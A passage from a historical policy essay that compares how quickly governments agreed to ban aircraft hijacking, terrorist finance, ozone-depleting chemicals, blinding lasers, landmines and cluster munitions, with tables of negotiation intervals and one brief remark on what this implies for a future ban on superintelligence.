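| 1971 | 25 | 30 | Hague Convention enters into force (October) |
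| 1972 | 27 | 30 | United States orders tighter screening (January) |
| 1973 | 1 | 20 | United States screens all passengers (January) and reaches an agreement with Cuba (February) |
| 1974 | 3 | 17 | |

### The Hague Convention

ICAO asked a group of 13 countries to draft a new treaty, and the group first met in February 1969. The United States proposed requiring countries to send a hijacker back to the aircraft's home country, unless the hijacker was one of their own citizens. No other country in the group supported this. Only Colombia agreed with the United States that hijacking should not count as a political offence, for which governments often refuse extradition. The majority wanted each country to make hijacking a crime but keep its usual freedom over whom to extradite or prosecute. ICAO's legal committee approved a draft in March 1970 by 17 votes to none, according to ICAO's *Draft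 Convention on the Unlawful Seizure of Aircraft* (1970). That July, a British minister told Parliament that a conference in The Hague would consider the draft in December, according to Hansard (1970).

Governments therefore already had a draft treaty and a conference date before the hijackings that made the treaty urgent. On 6 September 1970 members of the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine began seizing airliners. They took three to Dawson's Field in Jordan and one to Cairo, and held passengers hostage to win the release of prisoners in other countries. On 11 September President Nixon put armed guards on American flights and called on countries to stop air services to any state that sheltered such hijackers. The United States put this proposal to ICAO's council on 18 September, but the council agreed only that governments should consult each other about possible joint action.

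Seventy-seven countries attended the conference in The Hague. The conference approved the treaty on 16 December with no votes against and abstentions from Algeria and Chile, and 50 of the countries signed it. It made the draft stricter by requiring each party to be able to try any hijacker found on its territory, wherever the hijacking had taken place. A country that did not extradite a hijacker had to send the case to its prosecutors, whatever the hijacker's motive. But the treaty contained no absolute duty to extradite and no sanctions against countries that sheltered hijackers.

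The convention entered into force on 14 October 1971. Its first fifteen parties included the United States, the Soviet Union and Jordan, but not Cuba, the destination most American hijackers had chosen. A legal commentary, *The Hague Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Seizure of Aircraft*, says that governments had seldom reacted so quickly to an international wrong. However, ICAO had started work 27 months before the signing.

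A treaty on aircraft sabotage gives a better idea of how quickly governments could write a ban from scratch. On 21 February 1970 bombs exploded on two European airliners, and one of them crashed, killing 47 people. ICAO's members met in June and ordered a treaty, lawyers drafted it in London that autumn, and governments signed it in Montreal on 23 September 1971, 19 months after the bombings. Even then, the negotiators could copy rules on prosecution and extradition from the Hague Convention.

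### Whether law or screening ended the wave

The Hague Convention had no visible effect on hijackings of American airliners. Hijackers targeted 27 in 1972, the convention's first full year in force, compared with 25 the year before. Attempts on foreign airliners fell from 49 in 1970 to 30 in 1971, which is somewhat more consistent with the treaty having an effect, but it wasn't binding on any country for most of 1971.

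The number of American hijacking attempts fell to one in 1973, after the government made every airline screen its passengers. In August 1961 the head of the Federal Aviation Agency had already told the Senate that airlines could search everyone boarding a flight that might reach Cuba, but he called it "a very drastic step". From 1969 some airlines voluntarily used a checklist of suspicious behaviour to choose a few passengers for a metal detector. According to *The Skies Belong to Us* (Koerner, 2013), the checklist's designer wanted it to pick out no more than three passengers per thousand.

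Two violent hijackings in the autumn of 1972 persuaded the U.S. government to require screening of all passengers. In October hijackers bound for Cuba killed a ticket agent, and in November three men seized a Southern Airways flight and seriously wounded the copilot, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. The Federal Aviation Administration issued an emergency rule in December, and screening became compulsory on 5 January 1973, eight weeks after the Southern Airways hijacking. The agency could impose screening within the United States without waiting for any other country.

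The effect of screening is hard to separate from that of two other changes made at almost the same time. In February 1973 the United States and Cuba agreed to return hijackers or put them on trial, and American airports began posting police at passenger checkpoints. Dugan and colleagues analysed 826 hijacking attempts between 1947 and 1985. They treated the three changes as a single package and did not test the effect of the Hague Convention. Their estimates imply that the package reduced the rate of new attempts by about 80 per cent on flights from American airports and by nearly half elsewhere.

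The agreement with Cuba probably explains only a small part of the fall. *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, by the economist Landes, found that the share of hijackers trying to reach Cuba had already dropped from 96 per cent in 1969 to 25 per cent in 1972. Many later hijackers wanted ransom instead. Landes estimated that without screening, and with the chance of catching a hijacker still at its 1972 level, there would have been 41 to 67 more American hijackings from 1973 to 1976 than the 11 that took place. He also considered whether hijacking was a fad that was dying out anyway, using foreign hijackings to measure the fad's strength, and found that the risk of arrest mattered more.

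A national law did help. Cuba, where hijackers most wanted to land, made hijacking a crime in October 1970, before the Hague conference met. Fewer attempts to divert flights there followed, and Dugan and colleagues estimate that the chance of such an attempt succeeding fell from 86 to 50 per cent.

Screening and the Hague Convention did not end hijacking worldwide. Our World in Data's *Airline hijackings were once common but are very rare today* counts 305 hijackings from 1968 to 1972, or 61 a year. U.S. Department of Transportation figures show an average of about 21 a year from 1973 to 2000. Dugan and colleagues found no clear effect of the 1973 package on terrorist hijackings, but they had only 123 such hijackings to study, too few to rule out an effect. The threat of prosecution could not deter the men who hijacked four American airliners on 11 September 2001, because they intended to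 die.

### Resolution 1373

The UN General Assembly adopted a treaty against terrorist finance in December 1999. It needed 22 ratifications to enter into force and had only a handful when the attacks took place in September 2001. At that rate, most countries would have stayed outside it for years.

The Security Council avoided the wait by using powers it already had. Countries that join the UN agree to carry out the Council's decisions, and Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets the Council order measures against threats to international peace. Its decisions bind even countries that have no seat on the Council and had no vote. A resolution needs nine votes from the Council's fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto it.

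The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1373 unanimously on 28 September 2001. The meeting lasted three minutes, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001). The resolution ordered all countries to criminalise providing or collecting money for terrorist acts, freeze terrorists' assets without delay and deny terrorists safe haven. Governments had 90 days to report to a new Council committee on what they had done.

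This speed was possible partly because the resolution's description of the crime closely followed the 1999 convention. However, the Council adopted only some of the convention's rules and only urged countries to join it. The resolution also did not define terrorism, a term whose meaning governments had disputed for decades, and it set no penalty for countries that failed to act.

Governments were quick to report to the committee, and every UN member had done so at least once by 2003. But a report did not prove that a country had passed adequate laws or used them. Without a definition of terrorism, governments could also decide for themselves whom to call a terrorist. The laws' effectiveness is harder to judge than that of passenger screening, because nobody can count the payments that banks and police fail to detect.

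### Resolution 1540 and the objection to lawmaking

The Council used the same method again on 28 April 2004, when Resolution 1540 ordered all countries to pass and enforce laws that stop terrorists and other private groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also required controls on related materials and exports. President George W. Bush had asked for such a resolution in September 2003, so it took about seven months, compared with 17 days in 2001. No attack had just taken place, and more governments questioned whether the Council had the right to make general law.

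Before 2001 the UN Security Council had mostly dealt with particular conflicts, but Resolution 1373 created permanent duties for every country. *The Security Council as World Legislature* (Talmon, 2005) quotes Costa Rica's representative as saying that the Council had legislated for the rest of the international community for the first time in history. Unlike a treaty, a Council decision binds governments without their ratification. *Anti-Terrorism Resolutions*, a critical essay, accepts that only the Council could make general law promptly. It adds that the resolution strongly influenced the debate on antiterrorism laws in India, which had no permanent seat on the Council.

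In the 2004 debate, India, Pakistan, Egypt, Mexico and several other countries raised concerns about the Council's mandate (Wang, 2025, *“Legislative Power” of the United Nations Security Council*). Britain replied that the resolution was not legislation and would strengthen existing treaties through cooperation. Britain's reply is hard to accept, because the resolution required every country to pass laws, including those that had never joined the treaties. Wang argues that the Council is not a world legislature but that its resolutions are still binding.

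Countries carried out Resolution 1540 even more unevenly than Resolution 1373. More than a dozen had not sent a first report twelve years after its adoption. The resolution is only a few pages long, but in 2016 the committee that monitors it listed 64,076 possible measures, or 332 for each UN member. A small country might have few officials to draft and enforce them.

The objections seem to have made the Council more cautious. It adopted further general rules on foreign terrorist fighters in 2014 and 2017, but Wang finds that it has largely avoided such lawmaking in the past decade. He attributes this partly to the lessons of Resolution 1540 and partly to changes in international politics.

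### The intervals

| Interval | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign, hijacking of American airliners | ICAO assembly's request, September 1968 | Compulsory screening, January 1973 | More than 4 years |
| Negotiation, Tokyo Convention | ICAO study, 1950 | Signature, September 1963 | About 13 years |
| Negotiation, Hague Convention | First drafting meeting, February 1969 | Signature, December 1970 | 22 months |
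| Shock, Hague Convention | Palestinian hijackings, September 1970 | Signature, December 1970 | 101 days |
| Shock, Montreal Convention | Airliner bombings, February 1970 | Signature, September 1971 | 19 months |
| Shock, Resolution 1373 | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Adoption, 28 September 2001 | 17 days |
| Negotiation, Resolution 1540 | American request, September 2003 | Adoption, April 2004 | About 7 months |

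The hijacking campaign would be longer, at about 23 years, if counted from ICAO's first study in 1950. Terrorist finance has no figure for campaign length because there is no clear date when enforcement began to work.

### Why these were easier cases

Hijackers and terrorist groups took no part in the negotiations. Most governments had nothing to lose by banning hijacking, and their own airlines and citizens were at risk. ICAO counted attacks on the airlines of 47 countries between January 1969 and June 1970. Even Cuba, which took in many hijackers, was a victim, since some of its own aircraft had been hijacked before the first American case in 1961.

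The hardest arguments in the hijacking talks were about powers that governments wanted to keep, such as the right to shelter people they regarded as political refugees. Negotiators resolved this by letting each country choose between extraditing suspects and sending their cases to its own prosecutors. The American plan for sanctions, which would have punished governments rather than hijackers, failed even in the weeks after the Dawson's Field hijackings.

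The Security Council resolutions also did not restrict the great powers' own activities. Resolution 1540 tried to keep nuclear weapons from private groups but did not require the five permanent members to give up any of their own. Rules that restrict those countries directly are much harder to pass. In April 2024 Russia vetoed an American and Japanese draft resolution against placing nuclear weapons in orbit, and a Russian draft covering all weapons in space failed the next month with seven of the nine votes it needed.

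## Ozone-depleting chemicals, 1974 to 1996

Governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, in nine months and signed it in September 1987. The original treaty only froze use of the main chemicals and then halved it. By 1992 governments had turned it into a ban that applied to rich countries from 1996. They succeeded in strengthening a weak treaty after signing it, an approach that had failed with biological weapons.

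### From the spray can to the Vienna Convention

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that companies used in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. They are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere intact. There, sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. Further reactions release the chlorine again, so a single atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Action on Ozone* (2000). Halons, used in fire extinguishers, release bromine, which also destroys ozone. The ozone layer absorbs most of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts.

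The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the theory that CFCs destroy ozone in 1974, before anyone had measured a loss. There was still no such measurement in 1977, when the US Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance that the agency could reasonably expect to harm the ozone layer and endanger health. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway soon followed. Manufacturers quickly found other propellants, which were often cheaper.

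The problem then began to look less urgent. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy 16.5 per cent of the ozone layer. By 1983 a UNEP committee put the figure at 3 to 5 per cent, and the European Community decided against further limits. Its existing freeze on production capacity had little effect because European factories could already make far more CFCs than Europe used.

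Treaty talks began in 1981 and took four years. The United States and its allies wanted to restrict particular uses of CFCs, as they had at home, while the European Community wanted others to copy its cap on production capacity. The Vienna Convention, which 28 countries agreed to in March 1985, committed governments to research and sharing information but required no cuts. In an accompanying resolution, the countries asked UNEP to arrange talks on a protocol to control CFCs, for signature in 1987 if possible.

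### Nine months of formal talks

In May 1985, two months after the Vienna conference, British scientists reported that early-spring ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 per cent since the 1960s. American satellites had recorded the loss too, but their software had discarded the readings as errors. Formal talks on the protocol opened in December 1986.

The chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, later described the talks to the US Senate. According to *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick, 2005), the European Community was the main opponent of controls and relied heavily on data from a few companies, including ICI, Atochem and Hoechst. His delegation once came across an official Community instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead. Japan and the Soviet Union also resisted. American industry had been more flexible, and in September 1986 a coalition of about 500 companies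 that made or used CFCs accepted the idea of international controls.

The US government nearly dropped its support for deep cuts in CFCs. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), a collection of declassified papers, shows that early in 1987 the State Department and the EPA wanted to cut CFCs by 95 per cent. The interior secretary, Donald Hodel, led officials who questioned the science and opposed any cut beyond 20 per cent. In May the president's economic advisers, initially sceptical, estimated that a freeze and a 20 per cent cut would prevent about 993,000 American deaths, with benefits roughly 100 times the costs. They found that a further 30 per cent cut also seemed worthwhile. On 18 June Reagan wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." Six days later he approved every position the State Department had recommended. Benedick credits the secretary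 of state, George Shultz, but the papers do not show what changed Reagan's mind.

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the protocol on 16 September 1987, and the Soviet Union signed that December. UNEP's history says that 46 countries signed on the first day, but the official list in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) shows that the total took another year to reach 46.

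The Montreal Protocol could enter into force on 1 January 1989 at the earliest, provided that at least 11 parties, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it. Britain and the European Community ratified it 16 days before that date, and it entered into force on time. Like the 1996 nuclear test ban, the protocol depended on ratification by the most important countries, but it set a required share of consumption instead of listing countries as the test ban did, so no small producer could delay it.

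### How much the ozone hole mattered

Writers disagree about how far the ozone hole influenced the negotiators in 1987. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* says its discovery spurred governments to agree the Montreal Protocol. *The Negotiations Leading to the 1987 Montreal Protocol*, a teaching case by Goodman and Bogart, says it prompted the Reagan administration to step up its discussions with industry and foreign governments. Benedick, however, told the Senate that during the talks most scientists considered the hole an anomaly, because it did not fit their models and might have had natural causes. In his view, governments acted on a theory about future harm without a disaster forcing them to.

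The dates support part of Benedick's account. Governments had asked for talks on controls and set 1987 as the target before the British paper appeared. When governments signed the protocol, scientists had not yet shown that CFCs caused the hole. An expedition was still taking measurements in Antarctica during the final session in Montreal, and it announced its first results about two weeks later.

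But Benedick's evidence shows only that the hole was not accepted as proof. An unexplained loss of 40 per cent could still alarm politicians and the public, especially after years of falling official estimates. His account also gives the negotiators, himself included, more credit for foresight. There were other new reasons for concern, however. American CFC production had been growing again since 1982, and about 150 scientists had just completed the largest study of the stratosphere so far. The hole probably made the 1987 agreement easier to reach and perhaps stronger, but talks would have taken place without it.

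The ozone hole had a much clearer effect after the protocol was signed. In March 1988 an international panel of scientists reported that CFCs and halons were responsible for the hole, and that ozone had also thinned over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan. The models that informed the protocol had predicted neither the hole nor the wider thinning. Opposition to controls largely collapsed, and DuPont became the first CFC producer to announce that it would stop making them.

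### From a 50 per cent cut to a ban

The table gives the limits for rich countries on the chemicals that the 1987 text covered.

| Agreement | Five main CFCs | Three main halons |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze at the 1986 level from July 1989, 20 per cent cut from July 1993, 50 per cent cut from July 1998 | Freeze at the 1986 level, starting about three years after the treaty's entry into force |
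| London, 1990 | Phase-out by 2000 | Phase-out by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Phase-out by 1996 | Phase-out by 1994 |

Governments could move this quickly because the protocol let them tighten the limits on listed chemicals without a new round of ratifications. Under this adjustment procedure, the parties first had to seek consensus. If they failed, a two-thirds majority could decide, provided its members accounted for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. The decision bound every party, including those that had voted against it, six months after they were officially notified.

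Adding a new chemical required an amendment, which bound only the countries that ratified it. The count of ratifications in UNEP's *Information Provided by the Parties in Accordance with Article 7* (2002) shows that this was much slower.

| Agreement | Parties by October 2002 |
|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 183 |
| London Amendment, 1990 | 163 |
| Copenhagen Amendment, 1992 | 141 |
| Montreal Amendment, 1997 | 84 |
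| Beijing Amendment, 1999 | 38 |

Russia had still not ratified the Copenhagen Amendment ten years after the meeting. The same meeting had also brought forward the deadline for CFCs by adjustment. The new deadline applied to Russia anyway, and UNEP listed Russia among the countries that had missed it.

### Trade bans and the fund

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries outside it to address the objection Germany had raised to the opium convention, that manufacturing would move to countries without controls. Within a year of the protocol's entry into force, parties had to stop importing CFCs and halons from those countries. From 1993, they also had to stop exporting the chemicals to those countries and importing goods from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that had not joined was exempt from these bans only if it showed that it obeyed the protocol's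 limits.

Poorer countries had less reason to join, since rich countries had released most of the CFCs. An Indian diplomat told Benedick early in the talks, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." The 1987 text gave developing countries with low consumption an extra ten years to comply. In London in 1990, governments agreed to create a fund to pay the added cost of switching to other chemicals. It had a budget of $240 million for its first three years, and over the first six years donors paid almost 90 per cent of what they had promised. By May 2023 contributions had reached nearly $5.1 billion, according to UNEP's *Facts and figures on ozone protection*.

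China and India did not sign the 1987 Montreal Protocol. India Environment Portal's *Drop in consumption level of CFCs, halons* (1992) reports that both had only recently joined. The fund and the trade bans came at about the same time, so it is hard to say which persuaded the two governments to join.

### Consumption before and after

The figures below are from Voronoi's *Emissions of Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer have Fallen Dramatically* (2024), which reproduces UNEP data. They weight each CFC by how much ozone it destroys. Our World in Data processed the data and counted missing national reports as zero, so some totals may be too low.

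| Year | World consumption of CFCs (tonnes) | Change since 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 1,085,000 | |
| 1989 | 1,042,000 | −4% |
| 1990 | 732,000 | −32% |
| 1992 | 567,000 | −48% |
| 1994 | 359,000 | −67% |
| 1996 | 178,000 | −84% |
| 2001 | 110,000 | −90% |
| 2005 | 44,000 | −96% |
| 2010 | About zero | −100% |

Consumption had almost halved by 1992, before even the 20 per cent cut in the original text was due. Companies were preparing for a ban they expected, so the agreement worked faster than its legal deadlines required. In rich countries, consumption fell from about 900,000 tonnes in 1986 to 7,000 in 2001, including permitted uses such as asthma inhalers, according to *Basic Facts and Data on the Science and Politics of Ozone Protection* (2003), a UNEP briefing for journalists. In developing countries, it fell by only about 15 per cent over the same period, and most of them had until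 2010 to stop.

Enforcement was imperfect. Russia admitted in 1996 that it could not meet the timetable, and ten countries raised $19 million to help close its CFC and halon factories. Smugglers sold perhaps 20,000 tonnes of new CFCs a year in rich countries, often disguised as recycled gas, which was about 2 per cent of what those countries had used in 1986. The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs last for decades in the atmosphere. UNEP expects ozone to return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066.

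### Why the agreement came quickly

The small number of CFC producers helped the ban less during the talks than afterwards. Most production was in the United States and western Europe, so a few governments could control most of the supply. But this concentration also gave ICI, Atochem and Hoechst strong influence over the European position, and company executives often sat on official delegations. Once the producers accepted that the market would shrink, they had an incentive to compete to sell replacements.

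In 1987, replacements were ready only for spray cans. Producers had said in 1986 that they would need at least five years to develop substitutes for the two most common CFCs, and Benedick admits that the protocol's targets were beyond the best technology then available. Negotiators could reasonably expect substitutes, but they were taking a risk. The treaty created much of the demand for alternatives. Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for CFC substitutes in Washington, and AT&T announced a cleaner for circuit boards made partly from citrus fruit. By 1991, the protocol's expert panels had concluded that technology existed to replace CFCs in nearly every use.

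American leadership was probably essential to the 50 per cent cut, since the European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union all opposed going beyond the first 20 per cent. The United States was both the hegemon and a major possessor state, and it also had a commercial reason to want a treaty. The State Department warned that if the talks failed, the courts would probably force the EPA to restrict CFCs in the United States alone. The American share of world production of the two main CFCs had already fallen from 46 per cent in 1974 to 28 per cent in 1985, after the spray-can ban. A treaty would make American companies' foreign competitors bear the same costs.

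In *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, the political scientist DeSombre (2000) calls the case "Particularly Remarkable, and Remarkably Particular". It may therefore be a poor guide to other bans. CFCs were valuable, but their users wanted cold food and clean circuit boards and did not much care which chemical provided them.

### The intervals

| Interval | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
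| Campaign, rich countries | Molina and Rowland's paper, 1974 | CFC phase-out, January 1996 | About 22 years |
| Campaign, all countries | Molina and Rowland's paper, 1974 | CFC phase-out, 2010 | About 36 years |
| Negotiation, Vienna Convention | UNEP working group, 1981 | Adoption, March 1985 | About 4 years |
| Negotiation, Montreal Protocol | Formal talks, December 1986 | Signature, September 1987 | 9 months |
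| Shock, 50 per cent cut | Ozone hole paper, May 1985 | Signature, September 1987 | 2 years 4 months |
| Shock, phase-out | Scientific panel's report, March 1988 | London agreement, June 1990 | 2 years 3 months |

The campaign figures start from a scientific paper because the public campaign against spray cans grew out of it and has no clear founding date. The nine-month figure covers only the protocol, whose negotiators built on four years of argument in the Vienna talks and agreed only to halve CFC use. Governments took about 11 years from the first talks in 1981 to agree on the 1996 phase-out.

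## Landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers, 1986 to 2010

In October 1995 a conference in Vienna banned blinding laser weapons, which armies had not yet used in battle, but could not agree on landmines, which had maimed civilians for decades. The conference decided by consensus, so one government could have blocked either ban. Supporters of a landmine ban then moved the talks to a forum without a veto, and 122 countries signed a treaty in December 1997, fourteen months after Canada proposed it. The United States, Russia and China did not join.

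### Sweden's proposal and the Red Cross meetings

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare it illegal to use laser weapons against people. A few governments interested in such weapons objected, and most of the others thought the idea was science fiction, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* by Doswald-Beck (1996), a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) who took part in the later talks. The conference only appealed to governments to take care when developing new weapons. Sweden raised the subject at the UN in 1986 and 1987 and met the same indifference. *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, an article in the trade magazine Laser Focus World, dates Sweden's first proposal to 1973.

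ICRC staff then began to find articles about such lasers in military journals, and the organisation held four meetings of experts between June 1989 and April 1991. Participants at the first discussed whether anyone was likely to make the weapons in large numbers and whether they would usually blind people. At the second, specialists in lasers and eye injuries studied the technical details. At the third, surgeons and psychiatrists compared blindness with other battle injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. Thirty-seven officials from 22 countries attended the last meeting. They disagreed about whether existing law already forbade blinding soldiers, but most wanted a specific rule.

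Governments still saw no urgency about blinding lasers. Sweden got a chance to raise the subject in 1993, when France requested a review of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty has separate protocols for particular weapons, and governments can add new ones. The review was meant to tighten the protocol on mines, but Sweden kept pressing until the other governments left room for new subjects. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol on lasers, and only the United States opposed having one at all.

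### Why the United States changed its position

American military lawyers had concluded that deliberately blinding soldiers was legal, according to the campaign group Human Rights Watch. In the spring of 1995 Norinco, a Chinese company, offered a portable laser at an arms fair in South-East Asia, with a leaflet that listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes among its main uses. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck thinks these two weapons helped the campaign, because ministries that had thought such devices were far off, if they came at all, could now see them on sale.

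In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes, some of them dormant. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, supporting a ban. After an internal review, Perry announced on 1 September that his department would prohibit lasers designed to cause permanent blindness and would support negotiations. The Vienna conference opened three weeks later. The Pentagon later said it had wanted to stop a dangerous new weapon from spreading, and the Norinco leaflet had made it easy to imagine American soldiers as its victims.

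The chairman of the laser talks in Vienna scheduled only four half-day sessions. China, which had not said whether it would support a protocol, announced at the first session that it was ready to negotiate. Delegates finished the text on 5 October, the same day the US Army received orders to stop its rifle-laser programme. The conference adopted the protocol on 13 October, and it entered into force on 30 July 1998, after 20 countries had accepted it.

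Governments banned blinding lasers before any army had come to depend on them or had large stocks to destroy. ICRC's *Ban on blinding laser weapons now in force* (1998) describes the ban as the first since that on exploding bullets in 1868 to outlaw a weapon before its deployment on the battlefield. This slightly overstates the case, because Britain had put a laser on some of its warships in the early 1980s, and the United States sent two laser systems to the Gulf War but did not use them.

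### What the laser protocol left out

The protocol forbids governments from using lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness or transferring them to anyone, but it does not forbid making or storing them. Ten countries wanted a ban on production, but four objected that it would need verification, which there was no time to negotiate. An Austrian proposal for consultations on compliance also failed, mainly for lack of time.

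The ban on use is narrow too. Lasers that only dazzle are legal, although a laser that dazzles at one distance will blind at a shorter one. Armies may also aim lasers at optical equipment, and a beam aimed at binoculars reaches the eyes behind them. Doswald-Beck argues that such blindness cannot count as incidental, so the exemption for incidental blinding does not cover it, but a government could easily read the text differently. Britain and the United States insisted on much of this narrow wording because they feared that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with an ordinary laser rangefinder would face war crimes charges.

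Governments could agree quickly because they kept the lasers they valued, for measuring distance and guiding weapons, and gave up only a use that few armies had planned for. By mid-1996 Norinco seemed to have withdrawn its laser from sale, and Doswald-Beck knew of no other programme to build one for use against people. But Doswald-Beck had worked for the ban and was reporting less than a year after it was adopted, and the protocol has no inspections that could confirm this account.

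The laser protocol is the closest precedent among these cases for banning a technology in advance. Governments acted without waiting for thousands of soldiers to be blinded, which opponents of new weapons rarely achieve. But although they acted before the weapon was used in war, it had already been invented. Campaigners spent nine years arguing about a forecast, and the main obstacle was removed only when working devices were close to sale. A ban on superintelligence would have to come before its supporters had a working system to cite as evidence.

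### How the Ottawa process removed the veto

Six non-governmental organisations launched an international campaign against landmines in 1992, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ottawa Treaty*. They wanted to ban anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them. Government experts began revising the CCW's rules on mines in February 1994. The talks broke down at a conference in Vienna in October 1995. According to SIPRI, the conference completed only one of its two main tasks, the one on lasers. Negotiators tried again in Geneva and on 3 May 1996 agreed on tighter restrictions but not a ban, although more than 40 countries already supported one.

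Canada then invited governments that favoured a ban to a conference in Ottawa. Fifty took part, and another 24 sent observers. In his closing speech on 5 October 1996, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, asked all governments to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty that did not yet exist. Maslen and Herby (1998), who both worked for the ICRC and attended the final negotiations, say in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* that this surprised the governments in the room. At the time, most observers considered the rules agreed in May to be the strictest that governments would accept.

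| Date | Place | Countries | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1996 | Ottawa | 50, plus observers | Axworthy sets the deadline |
| February 1997 | Vienna | 111 | Governments discuss an Austrian draft |
| April 1997 | Bonn | 121 | They disagree about verification |
| June 1997 | Brussels | 156 | 97 sign a declaration supporting a total ban |
| September 1997 | Oslo | Those that supported the declaration | Delegates adopt the treaty |
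| December 1997 | Ottawa | 122 | Governments sign |

Only countries that had formally supported the Brussels declaration, and so endorsed a total ban, could vote on the treaty's details in Oslo. All others could only observe. If the participants failed to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority could settle the matter, so no single government could block the treaty.

In Oslo, the United States asked for an exception for Korea and another for mines built into mixed weapons systems. It also wanted to let countries keep foreign-owned mines on their territory. The other delegations refused. They considered letting any country postpone its obligations for a set period, but dropped the idea when the United States said the version on offer would not be enough for it to join early. Under the consensus rule, the United States could have blocked any treaty that lacked its exceptions. The Oslo talks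 did not require consensus, so it could only decline to join, which it did.

The Austrian draft borrowed from the CCW talks and the Chemical Weapons Convention, so negotiators again had wording to start from. They also settled for weak verification. Some governments wanted inspections like those in disarmament treaties, but the ICRC advised them not to let the question delay the ban. The final text requires each party to report to the UN on its mines and allows fact-finding missions when others doubt its compliance. Parties have four years to destroy their stocks and ten years to clear mined land, though they can ask for more time to finish clearing.

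Princess Diana, who had campaigned against landmines, died the day before the Oslo conference opened. Maslen and Herby list the media attention that followed and the firm chairmanship of Jakob Selebi of South Africa among the reasons for the conference's success. Her death may have made it harder to weaken the text, but 97 governments had already endorsed a total ban and the signing deadline, so it did not start the process. The treaty needed 40 ratifications and a further six months to enter into force, which it did on 1 March 1999.

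### The repetition for cluster munitions

Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and any that don't explode can act like landmines for years. When talks in the CCW again failed to produce a ban, Norway copied the Canadian method. In February 2007, 46 governments meeting in Oslo agreed to complete a treaty by the end of 2008. In Dublin in May 2008, 107 countries adopted the text, and 94 signed it in Oslo that December. The Convention on Cluster Munitions entered into force on 1 August 2010, after 30 ratifications. MAG, a charity that clears mines, says the landmine treaty inspired the convention.

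The success of the cluster munitions treaty makes it less likely that the landmine treaty depended on Canada's daring and Princess Diana's death. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out again. Ukraine also stayed out of the cluster munitions treaty, and a UN commission of inquiry found that it had probably used the weapons around the city of Izium in 2022.

### The intervals

| Interval | Start | End | Length |
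|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign, blinding lasers | Swedish and Swiss proposal, 1986 | American and Chinese weapons withdrawn, 1995–96 | 9 to 10 years |
| Campaign, landmines | Six organisations, 1992 | Not reached | 34 years so far |
| Campaign, cluster munitions | Campaign coalition, 2003 | Not reached | 23 years so far |
| Negotiation, laser protocol | Work on a text, January 1995 | Adoption, October 1995 | 9 months |
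| Negotiation, CCW mine rules | Experts' first meeting, February 1994 | Adoption, May 1996 | 2 years 2 months |
| Negotiation, landmine treaty | Vienna meeting, February 1997 | Signature, December 1997 | About 10 months |
| Negotiation, cluster munitions | Oslo meeting, February 2007 | Signature, December 2008 | 22 months |

Governments took more than twice as long to agree on weak landmine rules in talks that allowed a veto as they took to agree on a total ban in the Ottawa process, which had no veto. This comparison somewhat overstates the speed of the Ottawa process, because its negotiators had already gone through many of the arguments in the earlier talks. The two sets of talks took almost four years in total.

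No single shock produced the landmine or laser bans. For cluster munitions, the event that comes closest to such a shock is Israel's heavy use of them in Lebanon in the summer of 2006, about two years and four months before that ban was signed.

### Whether stigma restrains countries outside the treaty

Supporters of the landmine treaty argue that it can work without the main military powers by making the weapon shameful. The ICRC made a version of this argument during the negotiations, pointing out that no major treaty on the laws of war had universal membership at first, but most countries had still followed the rules.

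Production data give this view some support. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), from the campaign's research project, lists 12 countries outside the treaty that still develop, make or acquire anti-personnel mines, or have not ruled out doing so. Only four of the 12 (India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea) appear to be actively developing, making or acquiring them. The United States is not on the list.

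The trade evidence is weaker. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, so the treaty cannot have caused that decision. It may have made the decision harder to reverse, but in late 2024 the American government reversed it and announced two transfers of mines to Ukraine.

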